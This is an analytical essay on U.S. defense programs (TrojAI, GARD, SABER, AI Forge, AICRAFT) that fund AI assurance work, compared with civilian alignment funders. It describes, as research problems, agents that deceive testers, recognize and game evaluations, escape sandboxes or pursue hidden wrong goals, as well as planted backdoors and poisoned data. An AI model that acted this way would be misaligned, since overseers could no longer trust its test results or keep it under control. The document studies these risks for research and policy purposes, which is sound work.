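IARPA and the U.S. Army Research Office jointly issued the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019). They withheld the training data and ruled out methods that ask a person to judge the suspect model. These limits suit a buyer who has many models to check and no access to their training history. But the limits would have excluded the three teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's audit, since those teams consisted of people who could search the training data.

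The call scored each detector on the probability p it gave that a model had a trojan. With y = 1 for a trojaned model and y = 0 for a clean one, the score is

$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693. The agencies set the target at half that, 0.347, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time.

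Suppose one of the test models had learned a bad rule by accident. Its label would be y = 0 because nobody tampered with it. A detector that noticed the problem and answered 90% would score 2.3 on that model, more than six times the target, so the measure would penalize the finding that an alignment researcher most wants.

The agencies knew about such flaws, which they called "endogenous errors", and discussed adversarial examples as a well-studied type. They stated that these errors were not the program's object of interest, and planned to make them rarer by training the test models defensively and giving real triggers a minimum size. The call did not settle everything the program studied, since TrojAI's testers later looked for natural trojans in a side study. But IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), a short summary of the program, still describes its aim as defense against "intentional, malicious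 attacks".

The call also described later stages in which only 2% of models would have trojans, which is closer to what a buyer would face than the even split the testers used.

GARD's full name includes the word "deception", which alignment researchers use for a model that misleads people. DARPA's call instead uses it for attacks on models, which "induce incorrect behavior in ML systems by manipulating their inputs". The threat model was otherwise broad, but it included only outside attackers: those who know everything about a model, those who can only send it queries, and those who can do neither.

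### SABER's vehicles and drones

SABER began six years after GARD, when language models were already in wide use, but its threat model covers a narrower range of models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) limits the program to discriminative models, which interpret data instead of generating it, because these will become common in military systems first. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency told a prospective applicant that language models were out of scope.

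SABER addresses a gap in earlier research. In most published attacks, the attacker has the model's weights and full control of its input. SABER's red team starts without passwords or weights and has to contend with weather, glare and moving cameras. In the first of two nine-month exercises, the team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes.

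DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a formula:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when not attacked. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights. DARPA expects ARTE to rise above its starting value by 10%, then 20%, then 40% during each exercise.

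Suppose the weights are each one third and an attack has P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. The denominator is 0.5, so ARTE is 2. If the team then cuts both T and C to 0.3, ARTE rises 25% to 2.5, even though the vehicle loses no more speed than before. The measure gives higher scores to attacks that an enemy could realistically carry out, which is useful to know before a battle.

However, the formula can't detect a wrong goal, because any fault that is present both with and without an attacker cancels out. If a vehicle averages 10 meters per second normally and 6 under attack, P is 0.6. If training had also taught it to take a pointless detour that halves both speeds, they would fall to 5 and 3, and P would still be 0.6.

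### Alignment in In the Moment

DARPA announced its In the Moment program in March 2022 and openly used the word "alignment", though in its own sense. The program deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer. Its test case is medical triage, first for small military units and then for mass-casualty events. Experienced medics may disagree about whether to treat the worst-injured person first or the person most likely to survive, so nobody can score an algorithm by counting its errors.

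DARPA's solution was to use people as the standard. Researchers give trusted experts difficult scenarios and infer attributes that shape their decisions. They then give an algorithm the same scenarios and calculate an alignment score, which measures how close its decisions are to an expert's. In a simplified example, an expert's choices might indicate a risk tolerance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the algorithm's 0.6. The gap of 0.2 would lower the algorithm's alignment score with that expert, though the algorithm might match a more cautious medic exactly. DARPA also wanted the score to predict whether people would trust the algorithm enough to let it decide for them.

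This work is relevant to the missing loss because it offers a way to judge behavior when no correct answer exists. It resembles preference learning, and it fits the definition used by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is based on whether a model's outputs reflect human preferences or values. But the score compares decisions, so an algorithm that had learned to copy experts only in situations like the test scenarios would score as well as one that shared their priorities everywhere. If commanders delegated decisions because of a high score, they could end up relying on the algorithm in the unusual cases that the scenarios had missed.

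### How AI Forge chose its problems

AI Forge originated in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025. As DARPA notes, the plan called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Those three subjects became the program's research areas. The plan named NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, as partners.

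Eight frontier AI companies and the defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the detailed problems at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities, which do the research, received the list of problems in June.

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the program's manager, Matthew Marge (2026), argues that the program is needed because companies optimize for speed and usefulness, national security needs systems that people can trust under attack, and the market will not close that gap on its own. Marge's plan puts the companies on a scientific advisory board and the agencies on a separate national security board, with DARPA and NSF leading the governing council. Projects can get computing power and frontier model credits that few universities could otherwise afford on the same scale.

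DARPA tells the companies that taking part can increase their credibility in national security and let them help shape the tools that will verify future AI systems. The companies know their models best, and their involvement could steer the program toward problems they consider serious, but also toward problems whose solutions would help them win defense contracts.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that preceded the call, asked universities to rank the three areas by interest. It also asked about their partnerships with defense contractors and their record of getting research into use. DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. With 15 challenges on the list, many might get no project in a given year, so the list alone is a poor guide to what the program will study.

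### The fifteen challenges

DARPA's June 2026 guide gives each challenge a driving question and a short account of what goes wrong. The problem described comes from the system itself in some challenges and from an attacker in others.

| Challenge | Aim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | |
| Causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict their behavior under stress | The system departs from expected performance |
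| Black-box analysis | Trace a late failure to its cause without seeing inside the model | An earlier interaction, an outside input or gradual drift |
| Automated interpretability | Produce and check explanations for different users | Explanations are fluent but false |
| Agentic interpretability | Reconstruct why an agent took a series of actions | Flawed reasoning, brittle plans, unsafe use of tools |
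| Evaluation for scientific discovery | Judge results that exceed human expertise | Experts cannot easily tell whether a result is right |
| **Control** | | |
| Verifiable steerability | Have models follow intent and ask for help when unsure | Goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization |
| Provenance | Know where each part of a system came from and what has changed | Errors and misalignments spread between components |
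| Secure sandboxing | Keep agents within permitted bounds | Internal misalignment and emergent behavior |
| Runtime control | Correct an agent while it works | The agent departs from its operator's intent |
| Predictive evaluation | Make test results a good guide to real use | Deception, goal drift and agents that game tests |
| **Adversarial robustness** | | |
| Training data compromise | Limit the effect of poisoned data | Attackers plant backdoors |
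| Interactive AI | Defend systems against attackers who learn as they go | Attackers, including other AI systems, probe for weaknesses |
| Multi-agent systems | Keep a group working when some members are compromised | Attackers take over agents or send false information |
| Continual learning | Let systems learn safely from new data | Attackers corrupt the model over time |
| Benchmarks | Measure robustness well enough to support certification | Existing tests don't reflect real attacks |

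Wrong goals and deception by the system are central to three challenges in the control area: steerability, sandboxing and predictive evaluation. DARPA is plainest about this in the sandboxing text. It describes internal misalignment as a case "where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent" and asks researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy. Unlike the threat models of TrojAI, GARD and SABER, this one does not require an enemy.

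Under predictive evaluation, DARPA wants red teams to look for deception by the agent and acknowledges that capable agents may learn to recognize a test. It also wants estimates of rare catastrophic failures, not just average performance. ARC's plan has much the same goal.

Two other challenges are close to alignment research, though neither is mainly about wrong goals. The provenance challenge covers AI agents that write code, generate training data or adjust other models, and DARPA warns that misalignments could pass from one system to the next. CNAS described the same danger in models that help build their successors. The scientific discovery challenge concerns how people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. DARPA says progress depends partly on "scalable oversight", an alignment term for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and on checking whether automated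 judges are reliable. Of the 15 challenges, this one deals most directly with the missing loss, although DARPA presents it as a problem for chemistry, biology and other sciences.

The five robustness challenges all concern outside attackers. In the one on continual learning, DARPA holds that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". An alignment researcher might disagree, because a system that keeps learning after it is tested could acquire a wrong goal that the tests could not have detected. DARPA's text is mostly about what an enemy could do with the new data.

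### DARPA's definition of goal misgeneralization

DARPA's guide defines goal misspecification in the usual way, as a reward or training objective that fails to capture what people intended. It defines goal misgeneralization less conventionally, as "a learned capability that works during training" and then fails catastrophically in a new situation.

Di Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, counted a failure as misgeneralization only if the agent remained capable but pursued the wrong goal. By that definition, DARPA's wording fits an ordinary capability failure better than it fits misgeneralization.

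The difference could affect which proposals win. A team that made a drone's vision work in snow as well as in sunshine would satisfy DARPA's definition, because a capability learned in training would no longer fail in a new situation, even though the team had done nothing about goals.

The remedy DARPA emphasizes is a model that recognizes the limits of its competence and stops to ask for guidance when stakes are high. This would help a model that is unsure how to reach its objective or which objective its operators mean. But a CoinRun agent that has learned to go right instead of getting the coin is not uncertain about its goal, and it is highly competent at going right. Awareness of uncertainty would expose its mistake only if the agent still treated both goals as possible, and most training does not encourage that.

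### The second cycle and the awards

By late November 2026, DARPA had replaced the 15 challenges with nine. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists them under four headings, because assurance had become a research area of its own:

- **Interpretability:** predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them.
- **Control:** keeping agents within authorized bounds, checking that they remain steerable when objectives or conditions change, and controlling autonomous research and experiments.
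- **Adversarial robustness:** preserving a mission's integrity against adaptive attackers, and keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption.
- **Assurance:** verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise, and keeping the case for trusting a system up to date.

None of the nine titles mentions misalignment or deception, but in the first cycle those terms also appeared only in the explanations under the titles. The clearest change is that AI-run research now has its own control challenge, whereas in the first cycle it was one of several uses for sandboxing. The new challenge is closer to CNAS's concern about successor models.

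The word "mission" appears in the titles of two challenges and in the guiding questions for three of the four areas. The guiding question for control, for example, is whether people can keep effective authority over agents "as mission objectives change and automated AI capabilities grow". The part about mission objectives concerns a commander who issues new orders, while keeping authority as AI capabilities grow is a standard concern of alignment researchers.

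AI Forge had apparently not announced any awards by early December 2026, although DARPA had closed the first cycle by late August. In late November, the forum's front page listed the new challenges but no winners, and it still included a promise of a schedule for October 23. A 12-month project that started in December 2026 would not finish until late 2027.

GovSignals describes a rule that teams should release their work under permissive open-source licenses. An alignment researcher with no military connection could then reuse a method or a set of tests, provided the valuable part is released and doesn't depend on a company's private model.

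### AICRAFT

DARPA approached alignment researchers directly through a much smaller project, AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). AICRAFT is a "seedling", a small early test of whether an idea deserves a larger program. It is run by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company said the project was, as far as it knew, DARPA's first direct engagement with the alignment research community.

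AICRAFT is based on the hypothesis that alignment researchers have more ideas than they have engineering time to test. AE Studio planned to choose six ideas and give each a professional engineering team for two weeks. Each researcher would contribute about four hours in total and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers would contribute at least 60 hours. Applicants described a testable idea in AI control, alignment or interpretability in 500 words, and the company favored risky ideas that had no other source of support. Applications closed on March 27, 2026. DARPA could extend the most promising pilot by three months.

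AICRAFT's call prescribed no threat model, unlike those for TrojAI, GARD and SABER, so researchers could propose work on reward hacking or deceptive models without presenting it as a defense against an enemy. This makes AICRAFT the clearest case of defense money funding alignment research on the researchers' own terms. DARPA classed it as basic research, though some objected on ethical grounds to working with a military funder.

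The project is also tiny. Its six 60-hour pilots total 360 hours, about nine weeks of work for one full-time engineer. Two weeks is enough to run a first experiment but seldom enough to find out whether a positive result holds up on other models. The project also mainly tests a way of working. If all six pilots ran smoothly, DARPA would learn that researchers can direct engineers in two hours a week, but this would not show that any of the six ideas reduces misalignment.

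AE Studio promised each researcher a final report and expected to announce its selections by April. No public account of the pilots' results seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

AE Studio argued that military needs will push alignment research forward, because no commander can use a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. Commanders would indeed want to avoid such systems, but a buyer can reject a system only for problems it can detect. If a system with a hidden objective passes every acceptance test, it meets the buyer's requirement, and the developer has no further reason to look for the objective.

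### Alignment research or new vocabulary

Defense funders may now be supporting alignment research directly. AI Forge's texts on sandboxing and predictive evaluation describe systems that fail without an attacker because their own goals are wrong. The program also asks for scalable oversight, which reliability engineers rarely needed when people could check every answer. "Deception" has also changed meaning, since GARD used it for what an enemy does to a model and AI Forge uses it for what an agent may do to its testers. DARPA would have had little reason to add these problems if it had only wanted fashionable terms for its old ones.

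Alternatively, the calls may use new vocabulary for familiar aims. DARPA's hypothesis for AI Forge is that research in the three areas can speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. Several challenges require that safeguards not reduce a mission's effectiveness. The guide closes with a hope for performance "aligned with our national security interests", where "aligned" refers to whose interests the system serves. The definition of goal misgeneralization would also cover ordinary work on reliability.

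Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Alignment researchers also want safeguards with low overhead, since developers are more likely to use them. An agency that wants faster adoption can still fund good research on the obstacles to it, which may include misalignment. The stated purpose is therefore not enough to predict what the research will be.

The first reading correctly describes what DARPA has asked for in a minority of the challenges, but nothing AI Forge is publicly known to have funded supports it yet. AICRAFT did offer money for alignment research, but the amount was very small relative to DARPA's budget. The second reading is a reasonable forecast because reliability work is easier to propose, demonstrate in 12 months and connect to a mission, though the awards could still prove it wrong.

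### Awards and measures that would decide it

Two very different projects could win under "verifiable steerability", so readers will learn little from a winning project's title. One team might train a supply-planning agent to report its confidence accurately, and count how many deliveries it completes and how often it interrupts an officer. That project would improve reliability. Another team might train agents in settings where two goals lead to the same actions, then change the settings and count how often the agents pursue the intended goal. That project would study misgeneralization as alignment researchers understand it, and it could succeed even if the agents completed fewer deliveries.

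An award for producing and studying unplanned wrong goals in test systems, instead of planted ones, would also be strong evidence for the first reading, since no attack on a military system requires this. An award for testing graders against the models they score would be strong evidence for it as well. Awards only for operator dashboards, activity logs and defenses against poisoned data would support the second reading.

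AI Forge's current measure, the final demonstration, can't distinguish these cases well. It can show that a method works on an example the team chose, but a misaligned agent may also behave well in a demonstration. The older programs had stricter tests. TrojAI used independent testers, hidden models and a numerical target, and DARPA could adopt all three.

For example, testers could train several hundred agents in environments where an unintended goal earns the same reward as the intended one. Some agents would learn the intended goal and others the unintended one, without anyone planting either. The testers would move the agents to new environments to find out which goal each had learned, and would keep the results secret. Competing teams would receive the agents and the original training environments, and would estimate the probability that each agent had learned the wrong goal. TrojAI's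 scoring rule would work unchanged, except that y = 1 would mark a flaw that nobody intended. Such agents would be much simpler than a frontier model, and the testers would still have to think of the two goals in advance, but a team could no longer lose points for noticing an accidental flaw.

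## Money, people and tools

Even if AI Forge pays for alignment research, the total amount of such research may not grow. Whether it does depends on additionality, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it.

Suppose a company plans to spend $1 million testing whether its model cheats on coding tasks, and DARPA then gives it $1 million for the same tests. If the company runs only the tests it had planned and moves its own million to advertising, the grant adds nothing to testing. If it leaves $400,000 of its own money in the tests, total spending on them rises to $1.4 million. With S for total spending on the tests and G for the grant:

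$$\text{Additionality} = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{G} = \frac{1.4 - 1.0}{1.0} = 0.4$$

In that case, 40 cents of each grant dollar adds to testing.

Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can see what would have happened without the grant. Intel was the prime contractor for its team in DARPA's GARD program and described the work as a multimillion-dollar effort. Intel sells chips for AI, so it has its own reasons to study attacks on AI, and the public record does not show how much it would have spent without DARPA.

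Researchers' time matters as much as money. A defense grant reduces alignment research if a professor drops a project on deceptive models to lead one on drone vision, but increases it if DARPA funding leads a professor who had never thought about deceptive models to start studying them.

DARPA's case for AI Forge is partly that it would support research that would not otherwise happen. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems, and that the research needs both massive scale and close knowledge of a mission, which neither universities nor companies can easily combine alone. DARPA also hopes to make the research less risky so that frontier companies will invest in it later, in which case each grant dollar could add more than a dollar of research.

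The claim is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their models from cheating or misleading customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published much of the best evidence on both problems. But one use DARPA suggests for secure sandboxes is to stop an AI agent from leaking data between classification levels, and few companies would pay for that on their own.

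### What each sum pays for

DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports more than $2 billion of investment in AI since 2018, through a campaign called AI Next. This is the largest figure in the debate, but it covers AI in general, so it is easy to misread as spending on assurance. DARPA described AI Next as about 50 new and existing programs, whose aims included robustness and explainability as well as automating security-clearance checks and reducing the power that AI systems use.

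Spending on assurance alone appears to be much smaller. The request for GARD's final year was $10 million. One SABER contractor received $3.9 million, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

Several civilian funders explicitly support alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities, and announced its first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, issued a call for proposals on trustworthy AI in 2026 and a separate one on interpretability. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* covered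 technical research, and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its later growth.

| Funder and program | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, AI Next | More than $2 billion since 2018 | AI in general |
| DARPA, GARD | $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | Assurance |
| DARPA, SABER | $3.9 million for one contractor | Assurance |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | Assurance, with some alignment |
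| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, per project | Mostly alignment |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and reducing deception by models |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40 million over five months | Alignment |
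| Coefficient Giving, all AI safety grants | $168 million in 2024; $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical safety, security and building the field |

Even ten AI Forge awards of $3 million each in one year would total $30 million, less than a tenth of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone. The comparison is rough because AI Forge pays for computing separately, and Coefficient Giving's figure includes security work and programs that train newcomers. But the gap is so wide that AI Forge will hardly change how much money alignment research receives. It could still matter by paying for people or projects that the philanthropists miss.

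Funders disagree in practice about whether money is still scarce. Coefficient Giving reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. If so, another funder may mostly compete for the same researchers. The UK Alignment Project, however, received more than 800 applications and funded 60. Many of the rest may have been weak, since AISI shortlisted only 101. But Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting proposals, "even good ones", so some good work probably still goes unfunded.

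Public funding for alignment can also stop suddenly. In February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to make other academic grants. A defense program that issued a new call for proposals every six months for several years would be worth more to a university laboratory than its size suggests, because professors must plan years ahead when hiring students.

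### The same methods in civilian calls

Philanthropic calls for proposals include robustness, backdoors and interpretability, which defense agencies also fund. The two kinds of funders differ mainly in what they want researchers to learn from this work.

TrojAI treated backdoors as attacks that an enemy had hidden in a model. Open Philanthropy put them among its favorite topics because a researcher can plant a backdoor and then test whether standard alignment techniques find or remove it, as Anthropic's sleeper-agents study did. The backdoor stands in for a wrong goal that a model might learn in training without any enemy involved.

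On robustness, Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to adversarial training because that method had failed to produce language-model agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. It also wanted new ways to find inputs that make an agent competently pursue something its developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that might turn up in ordinary use. GARD's attackers, by contrast, chose their inputs deliberately. Another favorite topic, close to ARC's plan, was using a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of misbehavior too rare to measure by sampling. The call covered 21 areas, and the foundation warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its concerns about misalignment.

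Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) also starts from misalignment. It excludes searching for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) unless the search contributes to a science of robustness, and it excludes filters on a model's inputs and outputs, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. One of its questions is how to distinguish goal misgeneralization from error, confusion or brittle generalization. DARPA's definition of misgeneralization for AI Forge blurs that distinction, so a proposal to study a drone's vision in snow might meet DARPA's criteria but not Schmidt Sciences'.

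In its interpretability call, Schmidt Sciences asks for methods that detect deception and steer models away from it. It defines deceptive behavior as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and its internal representation of what is true or best. New tools must outperform methods that work without the model's weights. This is a demanding requirement, because plain prompting often beat the internal tools on AuditBench. XAI's teams did not have to meet it, because DARPA wanted explanations that helped users. Schmidt Sciences excludes work on adversarial robustness from its call unless the work also bears on deception.

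The UK funders draw the boundary by outcome rather than method. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two problems that projects can address: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and designing systems that do not attempt such actions. AI Forge's sandboxing challenge would fit the first, and its steerability challenge would fit the second if researchers studied wrong goals in AI systems.

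Defense money is hardest to replace for the research that helps alignment least. Charities are unlikely to fund attacks on a military drone, so nearly all the research SABER funds probably would not happen without it, but that research does not address AI systems with wrong goals. AI Forge's challenges on deception and goal drift are far more relevant to alignment, but several philanthropists and companies already fund similar work. Defense money would be most useful for alignment research that others are unlikely to fund, such as research on AI agents that handle classified data and may have wrong goals of their own.

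### Acknowledgments in research papers

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, so readers can trace some defense money directly. Four papers on objectives, robustness and model internals show different routes the money takes.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is one of the best-known formal treatments of alignment. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can do well only by learning what the person wants, so the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge support from several sources, including DARPA's Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX) program. As its name suggests, SIMPLEX was not an assurance program, so a search limited to GARD, XAI and similar programs would miss DARPA's contribution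 to this paper.

The 2017 network dissection paper and *Robust Principles*, a study of network design, also acknowledge DARPA. Both are about image networks, not wrong goals.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the 2022 paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues that introduced causal tracing, had both alignment and defense funding. They thank Open Philanthropy for an AI alignment grant, and DARPA for support through XAI and through SAIL-ON, a program on how AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations.

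None of this shows that the research depended on defense money. A laboratory with several grants may pay a student from whichever one has money left, and another funder might have covered the cost if DARPA had not. Meng and colleagues could perhaps have done the same experiments with the alignment grant alone. These four papers were chosen to cover different subjects, so they also do not show how common defense support is in alignment research.

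Acknowledgments can also understate a funder's influence. A grant may pay for a student's training or a laboratory's computers, and later papers that benefit will not mention the grant. Research inside companies seldom has an outside funder to acknowledge. For example, OpenAI employees wrote the study of reward-model overoptimization, and Anthropic led the work on sleeper agents.

Dates rule out program funding in a few cases where acknowledgments are inconclusive. DARPA announced GARD only after Madry and colleagues had published their version of adversarial training, and XAI ended before researchers introduced sparse autoencoders for language models. Neither program funded the papers that introduced these methods, though both may have helped to develop the people and ideas around them.

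### Models and software for reuse

Datasets and software can help alignment researchers who never received a defense grant. They are easy to copy, so a single important use could justify releasing them. GARD, TrojAI and Assured Autonomy all supported tools that anyone can use, but there is little public evidence that alignment researchers have used them much.

TrojAI's models look the most promising. Its testers built thousands of them and recorded which ones had trojans. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes another collection, also released by NIST, of models that TrojAI did not use in its published rounds. Some were extras, while others were too inaccurate or had trojans that worked too rarely. NIST warns that these models may be poorly trained, but some of the flawed ones may be useful because unreliable trojans defeated some of TrojAI's best detectors.

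The best-known studies of hidden behavior in language models did not need this collection. "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic's audit and AuditBench all trained their own models to study behavior such as flattery or a hidden loyalty. A road-sign classifier with a yellow-square trigger could not replace those models.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is easier to adapt, but its main documented uses are in testing classifiers and detectors, including military ones. GARD's contribution to ART is also hard to separate from other people's, since the library existed before GARD. Some of GARD's algorithms raise the same problem, because Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that DARPA's teams had created them with researchers at Google, who might have built similar tools anyway. DARPA's clearest contribution was to pay for a common testbed and make the results public to encourage others to build stronger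 defenses.

Marabou, the network verifier that succeeded Reluplex, also had several funders, including DARPA. An alignment researcher could use it to prove a property of a small network, such as a controller with a few inputs, but not of a frontier model.

Defense money may add the most by funding shared testing. A university team gains little from spending years building hidden models so that its competitors can test their detectors, and it has an obvious conflict of interest if it enters its own detector. IARPA paid separate organizations to do this work. Philanthropists could do the same, and Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks, but an agency used to running multiyear contests has an advantage.

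### Frontier models and computing

AI Forge might help universities most by giving them access to frontier models. Many experiments on reward hacking or deception need a model good enough to find loopholes, and training one costs far more than any grant described here provides.

According to GovSignals, first-cycle teams get cloud computing and credits for using models. Applicants estimate how much they need. There is no fixed limit per project, and the cost does not count toward their main budget.

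Funders outside defense also offer such credits. Schmidt Sciences offers its own computing resources and credits from frontier model providers, and the UK Alignment Project offered cloud computing, model credits and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. Credits normally let researchers send prompts to a model and receive answers, which is enough to test its behavior but not to train a probe on its internal activity. GovSignals mentions credits and computing but not access to weights. If the companies on AI Forge's advisory board gave university teams supervised access to the internals of their best models, the program would offer something few academics could get elsewhere.

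Overhead reduces the amount of research a grant can fund. AI Forge's first-cycle cap of $1.5 million includes overhead, while Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10% of a project's direct costs. If a university normally adds 50% to direct costs, a $1.5 million AI Forge award pays for $1 million of research. At 10%, the same total would pay for about $1.36 million. AI Forge's separate computing budget may make up the difference for a team that uses a lot of computing.

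### Who can take part and publish

Only U.S. universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, and each may submit one proposal per cycle. Nonprofits that do much alignment research, such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI and ARC, cannot lead, although a university may be able to include them as partners if Riverside Research approves. The rules bar national laboratories and federally sponsored research centers altogether. This excludes some groups with unusual experience in assurance, including Lawrence Livermore's robustness researchers, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which tested TrojAI's detectors, and the Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers built trojans with broad triggers.

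Citizenship is another barrier, because principal investigators and co-investigators must be U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers cannot be named as investigators, but they may work on a project, and someone on an H-1B work visa may even be its technical lead. Every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must file a separate justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage.

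These rules make sense to an agency that worries about espionage, but they reduce the number of people who might contribute. The UK Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries and, according to the UK government, made its first awards in eight. Schmidt Sciences accepts applicants from anywhere. A foreign professor in the United States without permanent residency could lead a project for Schmidt Sciences but not for DARPA.

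AI Forge projects should generally be publishable because they must be fundamental research, a category in U.S. policy for work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. In its request for information, DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not accept a shared framework for intellectual property, and it asked whether each university could handle controlled or classified information. A method might therefore begin as open research and become less accessible once a military agency adapts it, though the original version would remain public.

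Time limits may matter more than secrecy. An AI Forge project lasts a year and requires at least 20% of its lead investigator's working time, while Schmidt Sciences allows projects up to three years. A year is a short time to find out whether models trained in different ways develop the same wrong goal, especially if the first experiments fail.

### Researchers who change fields

If alignment is short of people, a defense program could help most by bringing in researchers who would otherwise work on something else. David Bau's move from image networks to language models is the clearest documented example. Samuel Marks then worked in Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University and later led Anthropic's study of audits for hidden objectives.

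The example shows that people can carry methods from defense-funded research into alignment, even after a program has ended. XAI may not have caused the move, though, because language models became the most important systems in AI during those years, and many researchers who had studied image networks turned to them without DARPA's help.

AI Forge aims to encourage such moves on a larger scale, with a freer exchange of people between universities, companies and government, but it has not yet documented any. DARPA takes the nearly 130 responses to its request for information as evidence of nationwide demand. But a university's response doesn't commit anyone to changing subjects, and many computer scientists will describe their existing work in whatever terms a large funder uses.

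Civilian funders are also recruiting. Open Philanthropy designed its 2025 call for proposals partly for people new to the field, and reported that many researchers had switched to safety in recent years and produced good work. The UK Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to apply the theory of incentives to AI. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

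DARPA may still reach people these funders do not, such as engineers with long experience of testing aircraft or military software. They know how to collect evidence about rare failures, and many would never think of applying to a philanthropic AI safety program. But an alignment researcher who joins a military project for its computing budget may spend a year improving a drone's navigation, which contributes to assurance, instead of working on alignment.

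## Effects on military capability and deployment

Defense-funded assurance research can lead the military to use AI more, even where it does not advance alignment. A commander who relies on an untested drone risks the lives of troops and civilians, and the official who approved it may have to answer for the result. Evidence that the drone behaves as required makes it easier to justify approving and using it. The military may then buy more drones, send them on more kinds of missions, or supervise them less. Assurance could therefore make each system safer but increase the total harm these systems cause.

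### Testing under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

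The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must show that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and place limits that commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption, as Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains.

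The directive comes close to addressing alignment because it refers to what commanders intend. But a targeting system with a wrong goal could still pass testing if that goal and the intended one led to the same attacks during the tests, just as the CoinRun agent succeeded on its training levels.

A company that cannot show how its drone behaves under attack should fail the directive's review. It has a better chance of passing if it has a good defense and a convincing way to test it. Research like GARD's could therefore lead the military to field weapons that it otherwise would not have.

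The obstacle may also shrink without new evidence. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 requirements seem to remain in force.

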